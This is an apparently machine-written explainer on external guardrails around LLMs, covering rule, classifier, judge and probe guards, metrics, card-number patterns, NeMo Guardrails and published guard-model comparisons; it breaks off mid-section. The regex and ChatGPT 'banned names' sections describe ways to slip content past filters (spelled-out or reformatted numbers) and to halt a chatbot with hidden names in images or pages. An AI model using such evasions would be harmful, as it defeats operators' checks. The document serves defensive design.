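# External guardrail models for LLM outputs: intercepting and rewriting answers, and keeping the guards working when the main model changes

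## What an external guardrail is and where it sits

An external guardrail is a set of checks that an operator runs around a large language model (LLM), the kind of program that writes a chatbot's answers. The checks cover the user's question, the model's answer or both, and the operator's software passes the answer on, edits it or replaces it with a standard message. The LLM that writes the answer is the *main model*. A *guard* is any rule or model outside the main model's training that checks its input or output, and the *policy* is the written statement of what answers may and may not contain.

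*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guards against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's training), defines a guard as a function that takes some content and returns either *allow* or *block*. The content can be the user's prompt, the model's response or features from inside the model as it works. On *block*, the system replaces the response with a safe one, such as a short apology. *Foundation Models as Guardrails* (Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues) uses a wider definition, under which a guardrail may also modify an answer or just flag it. The wider definition fits the products on sale better. For example, AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists masking part of a text alongside blocking all of it.

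### The path of one question

GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers from the British government's published guidance, is a convenient example because its builders have publicly described most of the steps. Suppose a user asks how to get a tax reference number. According to the Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (October 2025), the system first checks the question against patterns for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If anything matches, it rejects the question and tells the user.

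An LLM then sorts the question by what the user wants. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that greetings, requests for advice and questions that the guidance can answer each need a different response. A separate LLM call checks for jailbreak attempts. If the question passes, the software searches about 100,000 pages of guidance, split into about 700,000 passages, and gives the closest matches to the main model, which in October 2025 was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

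GOV.UK Chat sends each finished answer to an LLM once more, with a numbered list of things that an answer must not contain, such as personal data and political rhetoric, and shows the user only answers that pass. According to the developers' page *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the LLM returns "False | None" for an acceptable answer, and "True" followed by the numbers of the broken rules, such as "3, 4", for an unacceptable one.

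Commercial products work in much the same way. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a guardrail service that checks the input against all the configured policies in parallel. If the input breaches a policy, the service returns a blocked message. Otherwise, it checks the model's answer and then overrides it, masks it or returns it unchanged. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* also includes checks on retrieved documents, the course of a conversation and calls to outside tools, though it describes input and output checks as the most common.

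Chatbots usually show their text as they write it, but an output guard that needs the whole answer forces the operator to hold the text back. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* lists this delay as a drawback of output checks. To avoid it, some guards score the answer while the main model is still writing.

A guard may need to read the question as well as the answer. "Yes, you should" is harmless alone but may be a breach after "Should I cancel my claim?" *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a guard that reads each answer together with its question against an older pair of guards that read questions and answers separately. Hired attackers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on the combined guard and 13 in 695,000 on the pair. The combined guard's rate was roughly half the pair's, but it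 used about 50% more computation. Two weaknesses are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, though a lower rate is what one would expect.

### Four kinds of guard

A *rule* is a deterministic check, such as a pattern match, a word list or a format test. It reads characters and returns a match or no match, usually with the position of the match, which makes redaction possible. For example, Umbraco, a maker of web-publishing software, lets code-based rules redact the offending words in an answer. Its LLM-based checks cannot locate the problem in the text, so a redaction rule that relies on one of them produces only a warning. Rules take little compute, and anyone can see why one fired. However, they miss paraphrase. A pattern for email addresses will not find one that the main model has written as "name at example dot org".

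A *guard classifier* is a model, usually small, trained on labelled examples. It reads the answer, often with the question, and returns a label, in many cases with a category and a score. The guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for example, labels a text safe, controversial or unsafe, and also returns the kind of harm and whether the answer was a refusal. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such classifiers are never given the policy itself. The classifier has to infer the policy from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common, so someone must retrain it if the policy changes.

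An *LLM judge* is a general language model that is given a policy and a text and asked to decide whether the text breaks the policy. It returns a verdict and, if the operator wants one, an explanation. GOV.UK Chat uses an LLM judge to check its outputs. The operator can change the policy just by editing the prompt, but the judge costs more and takes longer than a small classifier. It also isn't always more accurate. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its own policy-reading model.

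The *activation probe* does not read text at all. As the main model processes each word or word-piece, it computes long lists of numbers, its hidden states, and a probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. The simplest version averages the hidden states from one layer over the whole text into a single list x̄ and computes

score = σ(w · x̄ + b)

where training fixes the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Since the main model has to compute its hidden states anyway, the only extra cost is this last bit of arithmetic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that their best probes, which were more elaborate than this one, performed about as well as full LLM judges at a fraction of the cost. They tested only the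 questions that users send. Cunningham and colleagues apply a probe to the answer as it appears. An operator that rents its main model through a remote interface normally has no access to hidden states and cannot use a probe unless the vendor runs one.

### Why add guards to a model that already refuses

Developers train most commercial models to refuse harmful requests, but this training is not reliable enough, which is one reason to add an external guardrail. Kramár and colleagues give this as their reason for monitoring Gemini, and OpenAI still puts classifiers around its main reasoning models even though it trains them directly on its safety policies.

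For most operators, though, the more pressing point is that they did not train the main model and cannot change it. *Output guardrails* (2024), a decision record from the GOV.UK Chat team, describes how red-team testers, people whose job is to make a system misbehave, produced problem answers that the team did not believe it could prevent by rewording the main model's instructions, so it added a check after the model. An operator can add, replace or remove such a check without touching the main model. How easily it can change the check itself depends on the kind of guard, since adding a line to a judge's prompt takes minutes, while adding a category to a trained classifier requires new labelled data. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes external classifiers as modular and easy to update, but notes that their fixed categories and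 finite examples limit what they can catch.

A guard can also enforce rules that only one service needs. Model vendors have good reason to train their models not to explain how to build weapons, but little reason to train them not to give advice on tax returns, which many customers want. The Government Digital Service does not want such advice given, and its output guard screens answers for advice, tone and language. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, cites flexibility and performance as reasons for building on top of a model's built-in safety.

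Finally, a guard leaves a record. When GOV.UK Chat's output check flags an answer, it gives the software the numbers of the rules that fired. The service keeps questions, answers and the details of each LLM response for 12 months, so an auditor can count how often rule 3 fired in March and read the answers that triggered it. When the main model refuses because of its training, the refusal is ordinary text with no rule number attached.

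### An invented service

The worked examples from here on use an invented service, and all its figures are invented too. The service is a benefits-advice assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day. Its policy allows it to explain the published rules on benefits, but not to repeat personal data or give personal advice, which means telling a particular claimant what to do. On an average day, 50 answers break the policy.

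The assistant has four parts around its main model. A personal-data rule searches each answer for patterns such as account numbers. A guard classifier scores each answer for personal advice. A *rewriter*, itself a small language model, edits whatever these two flag to meet the policy. A final re-check then runs the rule and the classifier again on the edited text.

Suppose a claimant writes that her working hours have fallen and asks whether to drop her housing claim. The main model replies that she should drop it and apply for something else. The rule finds no personal data. The classifier scores the reply 0.83, above its threshold of 0.60, so the software sends it to the rewriter, which replaces it with an explanation of how working hours affect each benefit and where to find an adviser. The new text scores 0.12 on the re-check, so the claimant receives it. If it had scored above 0.60 again,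 she would have received a standard message.

### Measuring a guard

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that all 50 bad answers are cases of personal advice. One day's output of the classifier might then look like this (invented figures):

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

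*Recall* is the share of policy-breaking texts that the guard flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable texts that it flags, here 199 of 9,950, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that break the policy, here 45 of 244, or about 18%, so about four-fifths of the answers sent to the rewriter had nothing wrong with them. Precision is low despite the high recall and low false-positive rate because bad answers are so rare that 2% of the good ones outnumber them. Accuracy would hide this problem, because the guard classifies about 98% of answers correctly, while a guard that never flagged anything would classify about 99.5% correctly.

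*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and comes to about 31% here. Published comparisons of guards often lead with F1, but it depends strongly on the mix of safe and unsafe texts. XSTest, one of the public test sets that Artificial Analysis used, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. A guard with the same 90% recall and 2% false-positive rate would flag 180 of the unsafe prompts and 5 of the safe ones, for an F1 of about 94%. An operator whose traffic contains few unsafe texts may therefore get a much lower F1 than the published one.

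All of these figures depend on the *threshold*, the score at or above which the guard flags a text. *AUROC*, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that a random policy-breaking text scores above a random acceptable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. It measures how well the guard separates the two groups, but not whether the threshold is in the right place. If every score fell by 0.1, the AUROC would stay the same, but some of the 45 would fall below 0.60 and reach users.

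*Calibration error* is the average gap between a guard's confidence scores and how often it is right. If the classifier gives 100 answers a score of 0.9 and only 70 of them break the policy, the gap at that level is 0.2. The calibration error averages these gaps over all score levels, weighted by the number of answers at each.

Users experience a guard's *operating point*, which is its false-positive rate and recall at the deployed threshold. The operating point should suit the harm. Cunningham and colleagues ran their guards silently on live traffic and flagged 0.05% of it. Such a low rate suits their subject, help with weapons of mass destruction, because hardly anyone asks for it. At that rate, a guard on the invented assistant would flag 5 answers a day and could catch at most a tenth of the 50 breaches.

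### Tuned on one model's text

The table describes the classifier together with the main model whose answers it scored. The builders of the invented assistant wrote the personal-data rule after seeing how that model formats account numbers. They trained the classifier on the model's answers and chose a threshold of 0.60 because that value separated the good answers from the bad ones. They adjusted the rewriter on the answers the classifier flagged and tested the re-check on the rewriter's output.

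Real guards are also trained on answers from particular models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a guard for which many of the training answers came from specific models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Base for unsafe answers and QwQ, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 for answers with visible reasoning. Other Qwen models labelled them. The developers added human-written answers for variety, so the guard was trained on more than one style, but not on answers from later models. A probe depends even more on one model, because its weights refer to that model's hidden states. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly tested probes on the same model they were built for.

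Operators change their main models over time. GOV.UK Chat's output guard ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in July 2024. By October 2025 the service had moved to Claude Sonnet 4, and in May 2026 the Government Digital Service wrote that it would keep evaluating new models. When an operator replaces the main model, the operator's policy stays the same, but the guards now receive text or hidden states from a model they weren't tuned on.

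## Writing rules that a program can check

A single sentence in an operator's policy often mixes something that a program can check with something it can't. For example, "Answers must not repeat personal data" covers card numbers, which have a fixed form, and descriptions like "your neighbour with the two greyhounds", which have no fixed form but may identify someone just as surely. The first step in turning a policy into guards is therefore to split each sentence into separate requirements and decide which can be checked from the characters alone. A rule is enough for those, but the operator needs a guard classifier or an LLM judge for any requirement that depends on understanding the answer.

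For the invented benefits assistant, the split might look like this:

| Policy sentence (invented) | What the characters settle | What needs meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Do not repeat personal data | Card numbers, email addresses, National Insurance numbers | Names, and descriptions that identify someone |
| Link to the guidance behind the answer | Whether there is a link, and to which site | Whether the linked page supports the answer |
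| Do not give personal advice | Almost nothing | Almost everything |
| Be polite | Swear words on a list | Tone |
| Use the agreed format | All of it | Nothing |

Banning a phrase is an unreliable way to block personal advice. A ban on "you should" would catch "you should drop your claim", but it would also catch "you should receive a letter within two weeks" and miss "I'd drop the claim if I were you".

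Some policies contain very little that a rule can check. NVIDIA's *Output Rails*, a tutorial that builds an office chatbot, has an example policy that forbids explicit, abusive, harmful and racially insensitive content, requires refusals to be polite, and allows the bot to advise staff on protecting the company's interests. A word list could catch some abusive language, but the rest of the policy can't be reduced to a list of words, and NVIDIA gives the whole policy to an LLM judge. The judge's prompt also needs work, since NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* describes its example prompts as only a starting point.

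### Patterns, lists and schemas

Most rules rely on *regular expressions*, which are compact descriptions of what a string looks like. In this notation, \d stands for any digit, {4} for four of them in a row, and [- ]? for a hyphen, a space or nothing. NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration* suggests this pattern for card numbers:

`\d{4}[- ]?\d{4}[- ]?\d{4}[- ]?\d{4}`

One pattern matches four groups of four digits, with a single space, a single hyphen or nothing between them. The pattern for email addresses matches a run of permitted characters, an @ sign, another run, a dot and at least two letters.

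Small details change what a pattern matches. The code \b marks the edge of a word, so a pattern for "password" with \b at both ends matches neither "passwords" nor "mypassword". NVIDIA's card pattern has no \b at either end, so it also matches the first 16 digits of a 20-digit number.

A word list is simpler still. The program checks whether the answer contains any string from a list of banned ones. The code in NVIDIA's tutorial converts the answer to lower case and looks for each term anywhere in it, even inside longer words. If the benefits assistant used that code with a list of swear words that included "ass", it would block every answer that mentioned an assessment. Matching only whole words fixes this, but the list then needs a separate entry for each plural and other form of a word.

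Rules can also require a string or check the format of the whole answer. Drupal, an open-source web-publishing system, has a *Regexp Guardrail* that checks answers against a pattern. One suggested use is to catch unintended formatting, such as stray markdown or raw JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data in named fields.

When the main model is supposed to return JSON, the operator can check the output against a *schema*, which lists the required fields and the kind of value each may hold. Suppose the example assistant must return a field called "answer" that holds text and a field called "sources" that holds at least one web address. The program parses the output, rejects it if parsing fails, and otherwise compares each field with the schema. With one more line of code, it can catch invented links by checking that each address was among the pages the search step found, but this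 doesn't check whether those pages support the answer.

### Sixteen digits

Even a simple rule, such as one for detecting card numbers, takes work to get right. Many organisations issue long reference numbers, and a pattern for 16 digits can flag those too. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, GOV.UK Chat treats any unbroken run of 16 digits in a question as a card number. This is defensible because the user can delete the number and ask again, but a user can't do that when the rule removes an answer.

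The usual refinement is the Luhn checksum, a piece of arithmetic that card issuers build into their numbers. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. For a 16-digit number with digits d₁ to d₁₆, the total is

f(d₁) + d₂ + f(d₃) + d₄ + … + f(d₁₅) + d₁₆

where f(d) is 2d for digits up to 4 and 2d − 9 for larger ones. The number passes if the total divides by 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that payment companies use for testing, the total is 30, so it passes. The documentation of a small open-source scanner, *Regex Rules*, pairs a card pattern with this check. NVIDIA's example uses the pattern alone.

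Suppose an invented case reference is 2026 1007 0004 531?, where ? is the last digit. The first 15 digits contribute 33 to the total, so the reference passes only if the last digit is 7. For any first 15 digits, exactly one final digit brings the total to a multiple of 10. One in ten random 16-digit strings therefore passes, and so does one in every ten references that an office issues in sequence.

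Suppose that 300 of the assistant's 10,000 daily answers quote a 16-digit reference and 2 repeat a card number that the claimant typed. A third test could look at the context and flag a number only if a word such as "card" or "expiry" appears within 50 characters of it. The results might be as follows (all figures invented):

| Rule | References flagged | Card numbers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
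| 16 digits | 300 | 2 | Under 1% |
| 16 digits and Luhn | 30 | 2 | About 6% |
| 16 digits, Luhn and context | 3 | 2 | 40% |

The context test removes most of the remaining false alarms, but it can make the rule miss card numbers it would otherwise catch. If the main model writes "the number you sent me was" and then the digits, none of the words the test looks for appear nearby, and the answer passes. The operator could instead exclude its own reference format, but claimants also quote references from landlords, courts and energy suppliers, which could still cause false alarms.

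A pattern can also miss real card numbers. NVIDIA's does not match numbers written with dots between the groups, in pairs ("41 11 11 11") or in words ("four one one one").

One remedy is to delete everything except digits before applying the pattern, but this joins unrelated numbers. An answer that mentions £12,570, £50,270 and 16 April 2026 becomes 1257050270162026, which is 16 digits long. The Luhn check rejects this string but would pass about a tenth of such strings. A safer program deletes only spaces and punctuation between digits and converts number words separately. Even then, no practical pattern will catch "it starts with 4111 and the other twelve digits are all ones".

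### An output rule in NeMo Guardrails

Operators can connect such checks to a live chatbot with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes the toolkit as a proxy, a program that sits between the user and the LLM and handles messages in both directions. Developers write its rules, called *flows*, in Colang, a small language for describing how a conversation should go. A flow can call an *action*, which is a Python function.

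An output rule for card numbers would have three parts. The first is the action, which takes the answer, applies the pattern, the checksum and the context test, and returns true if it finds a card number. The second is a flow that calls the action and decides what happens next:

```
define bot withhold card number
  "I can't repeat card numbers here."

define subflow check card number
  $found = execute find_card_number

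  if $found
    bot withhold card number
    stop
```

The third part is a line in the configuration file that adds "check card number" to the list of output flows. The toolkit runs these flows after the main model has produced its answer and before the user receives it. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* describes an option to run flows that don't depend on each other at the same time, which shortens the wait.

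An output flow can run more complex checks than pattern matching. The toolkit's ready-made checks include an LLM judge, a separately trained guard classifier, a tool that masks personal data, and a comparison of the answer with the retrieved documents. Another, which Rebedea and colleagues built to catch invented facts, sends the same question to the main model several times and uses an LLM to check whether the answers agree. The flow is fixed code, but when it calls a model, its result is only as predictable as that model's output.

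In NVIDIA's tutorial, a word rule and an LLM judge check the same answer. The developer bans the word "proprietary" and then asks the chatbot for a sentence that contains it. The main model writes that staff must keep the company's proprietary information confidential. The LLM judge, which applies the office policy described earlier, finds no problem, but the word rule blocks this harmless sentence because it contains the banned word. The three LLM calls took 1.42 seconds in total, including 0.40 seconds for the judge, while the word rule needed no model call.

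The tutorial's code also makes it easy to misread a result, because its LLM check returns true when an answer is acceptable, while its word check returns true when an answer contains a banned term. A developer who confuses the two will block good answers and send out bad ones. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, since version 0.24.0 an action can return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the text. The same version fixed a fault in one of the toolkit's engines, which had counted a safety check as passed when the software couldn't parse the guard model's reply.

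Colang was designed to steer whole conversations, and its rules for doing so are only partly deterministic. For each user message, an LLM first writes a short standard description, such as "ask about politics". If a flow exists for that description, the toolkit takes the next step from the flow, for example "inform cannot answer". This is the only step that strictly follows a rule, because the LLM then words the reply.

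Rebedea and colleagues tested this method on 231 banking questions covering 77 kinds of request. Some models, such as OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, varied the wording of their descriptions more than others. An exact match would fail for those models, so the researchers recommended matching by similarity. The same flows can therefore run more or less often depending on which LLM writes the descriptions. Rebedea and colleagues also recommend combining the toolkit with a main model that has its own safety training, rather than relying on the toolkit alone for safety.

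### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users found that it would not write the name David Mayer. Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, reported that ChatGPT replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat, so users had to open a new one. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that ChatGPT could break off partway through an answer and delete the text already on the screen.

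Users soon found other names that ended chats. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five that still did so after OpenAI had unblocked David Mayer, including the Australian mayor Brian Hood and the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain.

The evidence points to a rule outside the main model. Ars Technica found that the names caused no trouble for developers who reached OpenAI's models through its programming interface. IFLScience found that ChatGPT would write "David Meyer" and other variant spellings, as one would expect from an exact string match but not from a model trained to avoid a person. OpenAI first stated that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and a spokesman confirmed that the company had fixed the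 problem. OpenAI did not describe the tool or explain the problems with the other names.

The likely origin is a legal threat. Hood threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the misconduct. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI settled in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements, and infers that the other names came from similar complaints. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called this speculation. The Ars Technica reporter replied that OpenAI knew of his coverage and had not disputed it.

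His explanation is plausible for Hood but less so for the others. 404 Media quotes Turley's complaint that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against him, but Turley also told the outlet that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. The name of a man who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023 had no effect on the chatbot.

The rule stopped harmless answers. Many people are called David Mayer, and Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher sorting a class list that includes the name. The filter also gave outsiders a way to interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, put the name in faint type in an image of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

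The problem arose because the rule checked only for Hood's name, which a program can find by matching characters. The harm came from a false statement about him, and recognising one requires understanding the text. A better design would have used the name to trigger an LLM judge that checked what the answer claimed about him. Only a few answers a day mention any one person, so the extra cost would have been small.

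### Keeping the list under control

Rules are fast and always give the same result on the same text, so a developer can test one against a hundred examples in moments. NVIDIA's pattern check also records which pattern matched, which helps a developer investigating a blocked answer find the faulty pattern. A classifier's score of 0.83 doesn't show what in the answer caused it. The pattern check does not return the position of the match, so an operator that wants to redact the text needs a different tool.

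The rules' weakness at judging meaning is harder to fix. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) argue that toolkits such as NeMo Guardrails depend on handwritten rules and don't generalise to nuanced safety policies. They work for the games company Roblox and were presenting a rival approach, but their criticism is fair when applied to the rules themselves. Of the 25 categories in Roblox's own policy, a pattern could catch much of the profanity and some sharing of personal information, but it would be useless against bullying or scams.

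Handwritten lists also tend to grow, because anyone can add an entry in a minute to prevent a known embarrassment, but whoever removes it has to vouch that the problem won't recur. If Ars Technica is right about its origin, the block on Hood's name was about 20 months old when the public noticed it.

Suppose the team behind the benefits assistant adds three entries a week, and each wrongly flags one answer in 10,000. After a year the list has 156 new entries and may flag as many as 156 acceptable answers a day, three times the number of real breaches (invented figures). Because no single entry looks responsible, it helps to record who added each one and why, along with an answer it must block and a similar one it must pass. An operator can also count an entry's false alarms before enforcing it. For example, AWS's *GuardrailRegexConfig* has a setting that makes a pattern report its matches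 without taking any action.

Finally, a rule depends on how the main model formats its answers. NVIDIA's example pattern for US Social Security numbers requires hyphens, as in 123-45-6789. If the main model writes the number with spaces instead, perhaps after an update, the pattern misses it and the log shows no error.

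## Choosing a guard classifier and setting its threshold

Pattern matching cannot check whether an answer breaks the ban on personal advice, so the team behind the benefits assistant needs a guard classifier for that rule. The team has to choose a model and set the score at which it flags an answer. Published test results are of limited help in choosing the model, and the right threshold depends on data that only the team has.

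### How a language model produces a score

The usual design comes from *Llama Guard* (2023), which took Llama2-7b, a general language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained it further on a fairly small set of labelled examples. The guard's prompt contains instructions, a list of forbidden categories, the user's question and the main model's answer. The guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, the category. An LLM judge uses a similar prompt, but the guard is trained for this one task, so it can be a much smaller model.

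An operator that wants a score as well as a verdict can calculate one from the guard's *logits*. Before a language model writes a token (a word or word-piece), it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the conversion: keep the logits of the label tokens, ignore the rest, and rescale so that the label probabilities add up to 1. If u is the logit of "unsafe" and s is the logit of "safe", then

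score = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)) = σ(u − s)

where σ is the same squeezing function that an activation probe uses. For example, logits of 2.1 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe" give a score of 0.83. Only the gap between the two matters. A guard that simply writes whichever label is more likely is using a threshold of 0.5, which is a gap of zero, while the assistant's threshold of 0.60 requires a gap of about 0.4.

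The rescaling can hide a malfunction, so it is worth logging the combined probability of the labels. If the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 8%, "safe" 2%, and some unrelated word most of the remaining 90%, the formula still returns 0.8, even though the guard's most likely output is not a verdict.

The score also isn't a reliable probability. Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 public datasets and found that most were overconfident. For Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, an open guard from the Allen Institute for AI, most predictions had a confidence between 90% and 100%. The best guard for answers still had an average calibration error of 11.4%. When scores cluster near 0 and 1, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 may change very little, and the useful settings may lie between 0.98 and 0.999. An operator should therefore store scores to several decimal places, or store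 the difference between the logits.

A guard often needs to see the question, but the question can also bias its judgment of the answer. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe question and then with an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard flagged the same answers about 42 percentage points more often after the unsafe question, and WildGuard about 31 points more often. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use a separate prompt template for judging answers, showed almost no difference.

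On the benefits assistant, this fault would affect the answers that follow the policy best. For example, a claimant asks "Should I drop my claim?", the main model correctly explains the general rules without telling her what to do, and the guard flags the reply because she asked for advice. Lek and colleagues' test is easy to repeat with a service's own questions and answers.

### Newer designs

Newer models have replaced the original Llama Guard, mostly by improving on the same format. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 1B* still writes "safe" or "unsafe" and lists which of 13 categories were violated. NVIDIA's *nemotron-3.5-content-safety*, which builds on a small Google model, also accepts an image. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared guards on five public sets of answers. The original Llama Guard had an average F1 of 57.7%, compared with 66.8% for Llama Guard 3 and 78.8% for WildGuard.

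Qwen3Guard's generative version adds a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, doubling the share of safe training examples made a guard label some borderline texts safe instead of unsafe. The developers used this effect to find borderline texts. They split their 1.19 million examples into two halves, trained strict and lenient models on one half by varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples, and had these models label the other half. They labeled an example "controversial" if the strict and lenient models disagreed, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

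An operator can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On Aegis, another set of prompts, its F1 is 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. The people who labelled the two sets evidently had different ideas of what counts as unsafe.

GLiGuard (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, May 2026) is an *encoder*, a model that reads a whole text at once and produces numbers instead of more text. Its input lists every label, each with a marker in front of it, followed by the text to check. The hidden state at each marker picks up information about both the label and the text, and a small network turns that state into a logit. When exactly one label must apply, such as safe or unsafe, GLiGuard rescales the logits as in the label-token formula.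 When several can apply, as with its 14 kinds of harm, it applies σ to each logit separately and reports every label that reaches 0.5.

GLiGuard is fast because it produces all the labels in a single pass and has only 0.3 billion parameters. On one NVIDIA A100 processor, it took 26 milliseconds for a 64-token text and 73 milliseconds for a 1,024-token text, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426 and 486 milliseconds. Size explains only part of this gap. ShieldGemma's 27-billion-parameter version took 85 milliseconds for the short text because it writes a single "yes" or "no", while Qwen3Guard writes several lines. An operator that needs only the score could save much of that time by stopping a language-model guard at its label token.

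GLiGuard is weak on harmless text that looks harmful. On the answers in XSTest, which test for this mistake, its F1 was 74.3%, compared with 94.7% for WildGuard. Zaratiana and colleagues found that GLiGuard's harm categories sometimes reacted to surface cues. A benefits assistant has to write about domestic abuse, addiction and disability in acceptable answers, so its team would want to test GLiGuard on such answers before using it for its speed.

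Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard (September 2026) turns the question round. Instead of asking which label fits the text, it asks which label makes the text more likely:

score = log P(answer | question, unsafe) − log P(answer | question, safe)

To estimate these probabilities, the software hides about 15% of the answer's tokens and has the model fill them in, once given the label "unsafe" and once given "safe". If the actual tokens are easier to recover under "unsafe", the score is positive and the guard flags the answer. By default, the software repeats this with three random selections of hidden tokens.

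One argument for this design is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that, among all tests with the same false-positive rate, a test based on this kind of ratio catches the most violations. The proof requires the true probabilities, and LLaDA-Guard only has estimates, so the lemma does not guarantee that it beats other guards. The measured benefit is better calibration, with an average calibration error of 8.8% for LLaDA-Guard, compared with 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard and 10.9% for WildGuard.

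Lek and colleagues also had the same trained model predict the label directly, and its F1 fell by about 4 points on average across five test sets. This only weakly supports their approach, because they had trained the model to compare probabilities, not to predict labels.

ExpGuard has the usual design but different training data. Choi and colleagues argue that general guards miss harm expressed in technical language. One of their examples is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so obscuring it would mislead anyone relying on the valuation. They collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law, used GPT-4o to write harmful prompts around them, and used other models to write the answers.

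On Choi and colleagues' own test set of 2,275 items, ExpGuard had an F1 of 92.7% for answers, compared with 77.4% for WildGuard. However, the same process produced the training and test data, which favours ExpGuard, and experts checked only the financial part. Without the specialised training data, ExpGuard's F1 fell from 93.3% to 85.3% for prompts but only from 92.7% to 92.0% for answers. Most of its lead on answers must therefore come from something else, perhaps the general training data or the way it was labelled. For a team that needs an output guard for a specialised service, adding technical vocabulary alone may not be enough.

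### Comparing the published results

Each of these guards comes with a favourable average, but the averages cover different test sets. WildGuard appears in all four comparisons, so it can serve as a common yardstick. The table gives average F1 on answers only:

| Guard | Parameters | Public sets of answers | Average F1 | WildGuard on the same sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (generative) | 8 billion | 7 | 83.9% | 79.9% |
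| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 4 | 82.7% | 82.4% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 8 billion | 3 | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| ExpGuard | 7 billion | 5 | 78.5% | 78.8% |

LLaDA-Guard comes out behind WildGuard despite having the highest average F1 of all the guards tested. That average includes three sets of user prompts, and even with them the lead is only 84.91% to 84.83%. GLiGuard's result is impressive for its size, since it roughly matches a guard more than 20 times larger.

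Only Qwen3Guard has a clear lead, and part of that lead comes from choosing the better mode separately for each test set. An operator has to pick one mode without knowing the right labels in advance. This makes little difference on answers, where strict mode alone would average about 83.6%. It matters much more on prompts, where the reported average of 90.0% drops to about 86% if either mode is used throughout, which is below PolyGuard's 87.0%.

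The newer papers have the opposite bias. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard only in strict mode, and the scores Zaratiana and colleagues report for it match its developers' strict-mode figures. Both papers use OpenAI's moderation test set, where Qwen3Guard scores 81.3% in loose mode and 68.8% in strict mode, so both understate what it can do there.

F1 at a threshold of 0.5 is also the wrong figure for an operator that will set its own threshold. Such an operator needs to know how well the guard ranks unsafe texts above safe ones. Lek and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises a guard's results over all thresholds. On this measure, Qwen3Guard (94.1%) is ahead of LLaDA-Guard (92.7%).

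### Recall, over-refusal and latency

Artificial Analysis made the broadest comparison of guards by an outside organisation. It worked in partnership with NVIDIA, which sells several of the guards compared, but states that it carried out the analysis independently. It ran 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest through each guard, using the settings that the guard's makers recommend, and published the prompt text it used.

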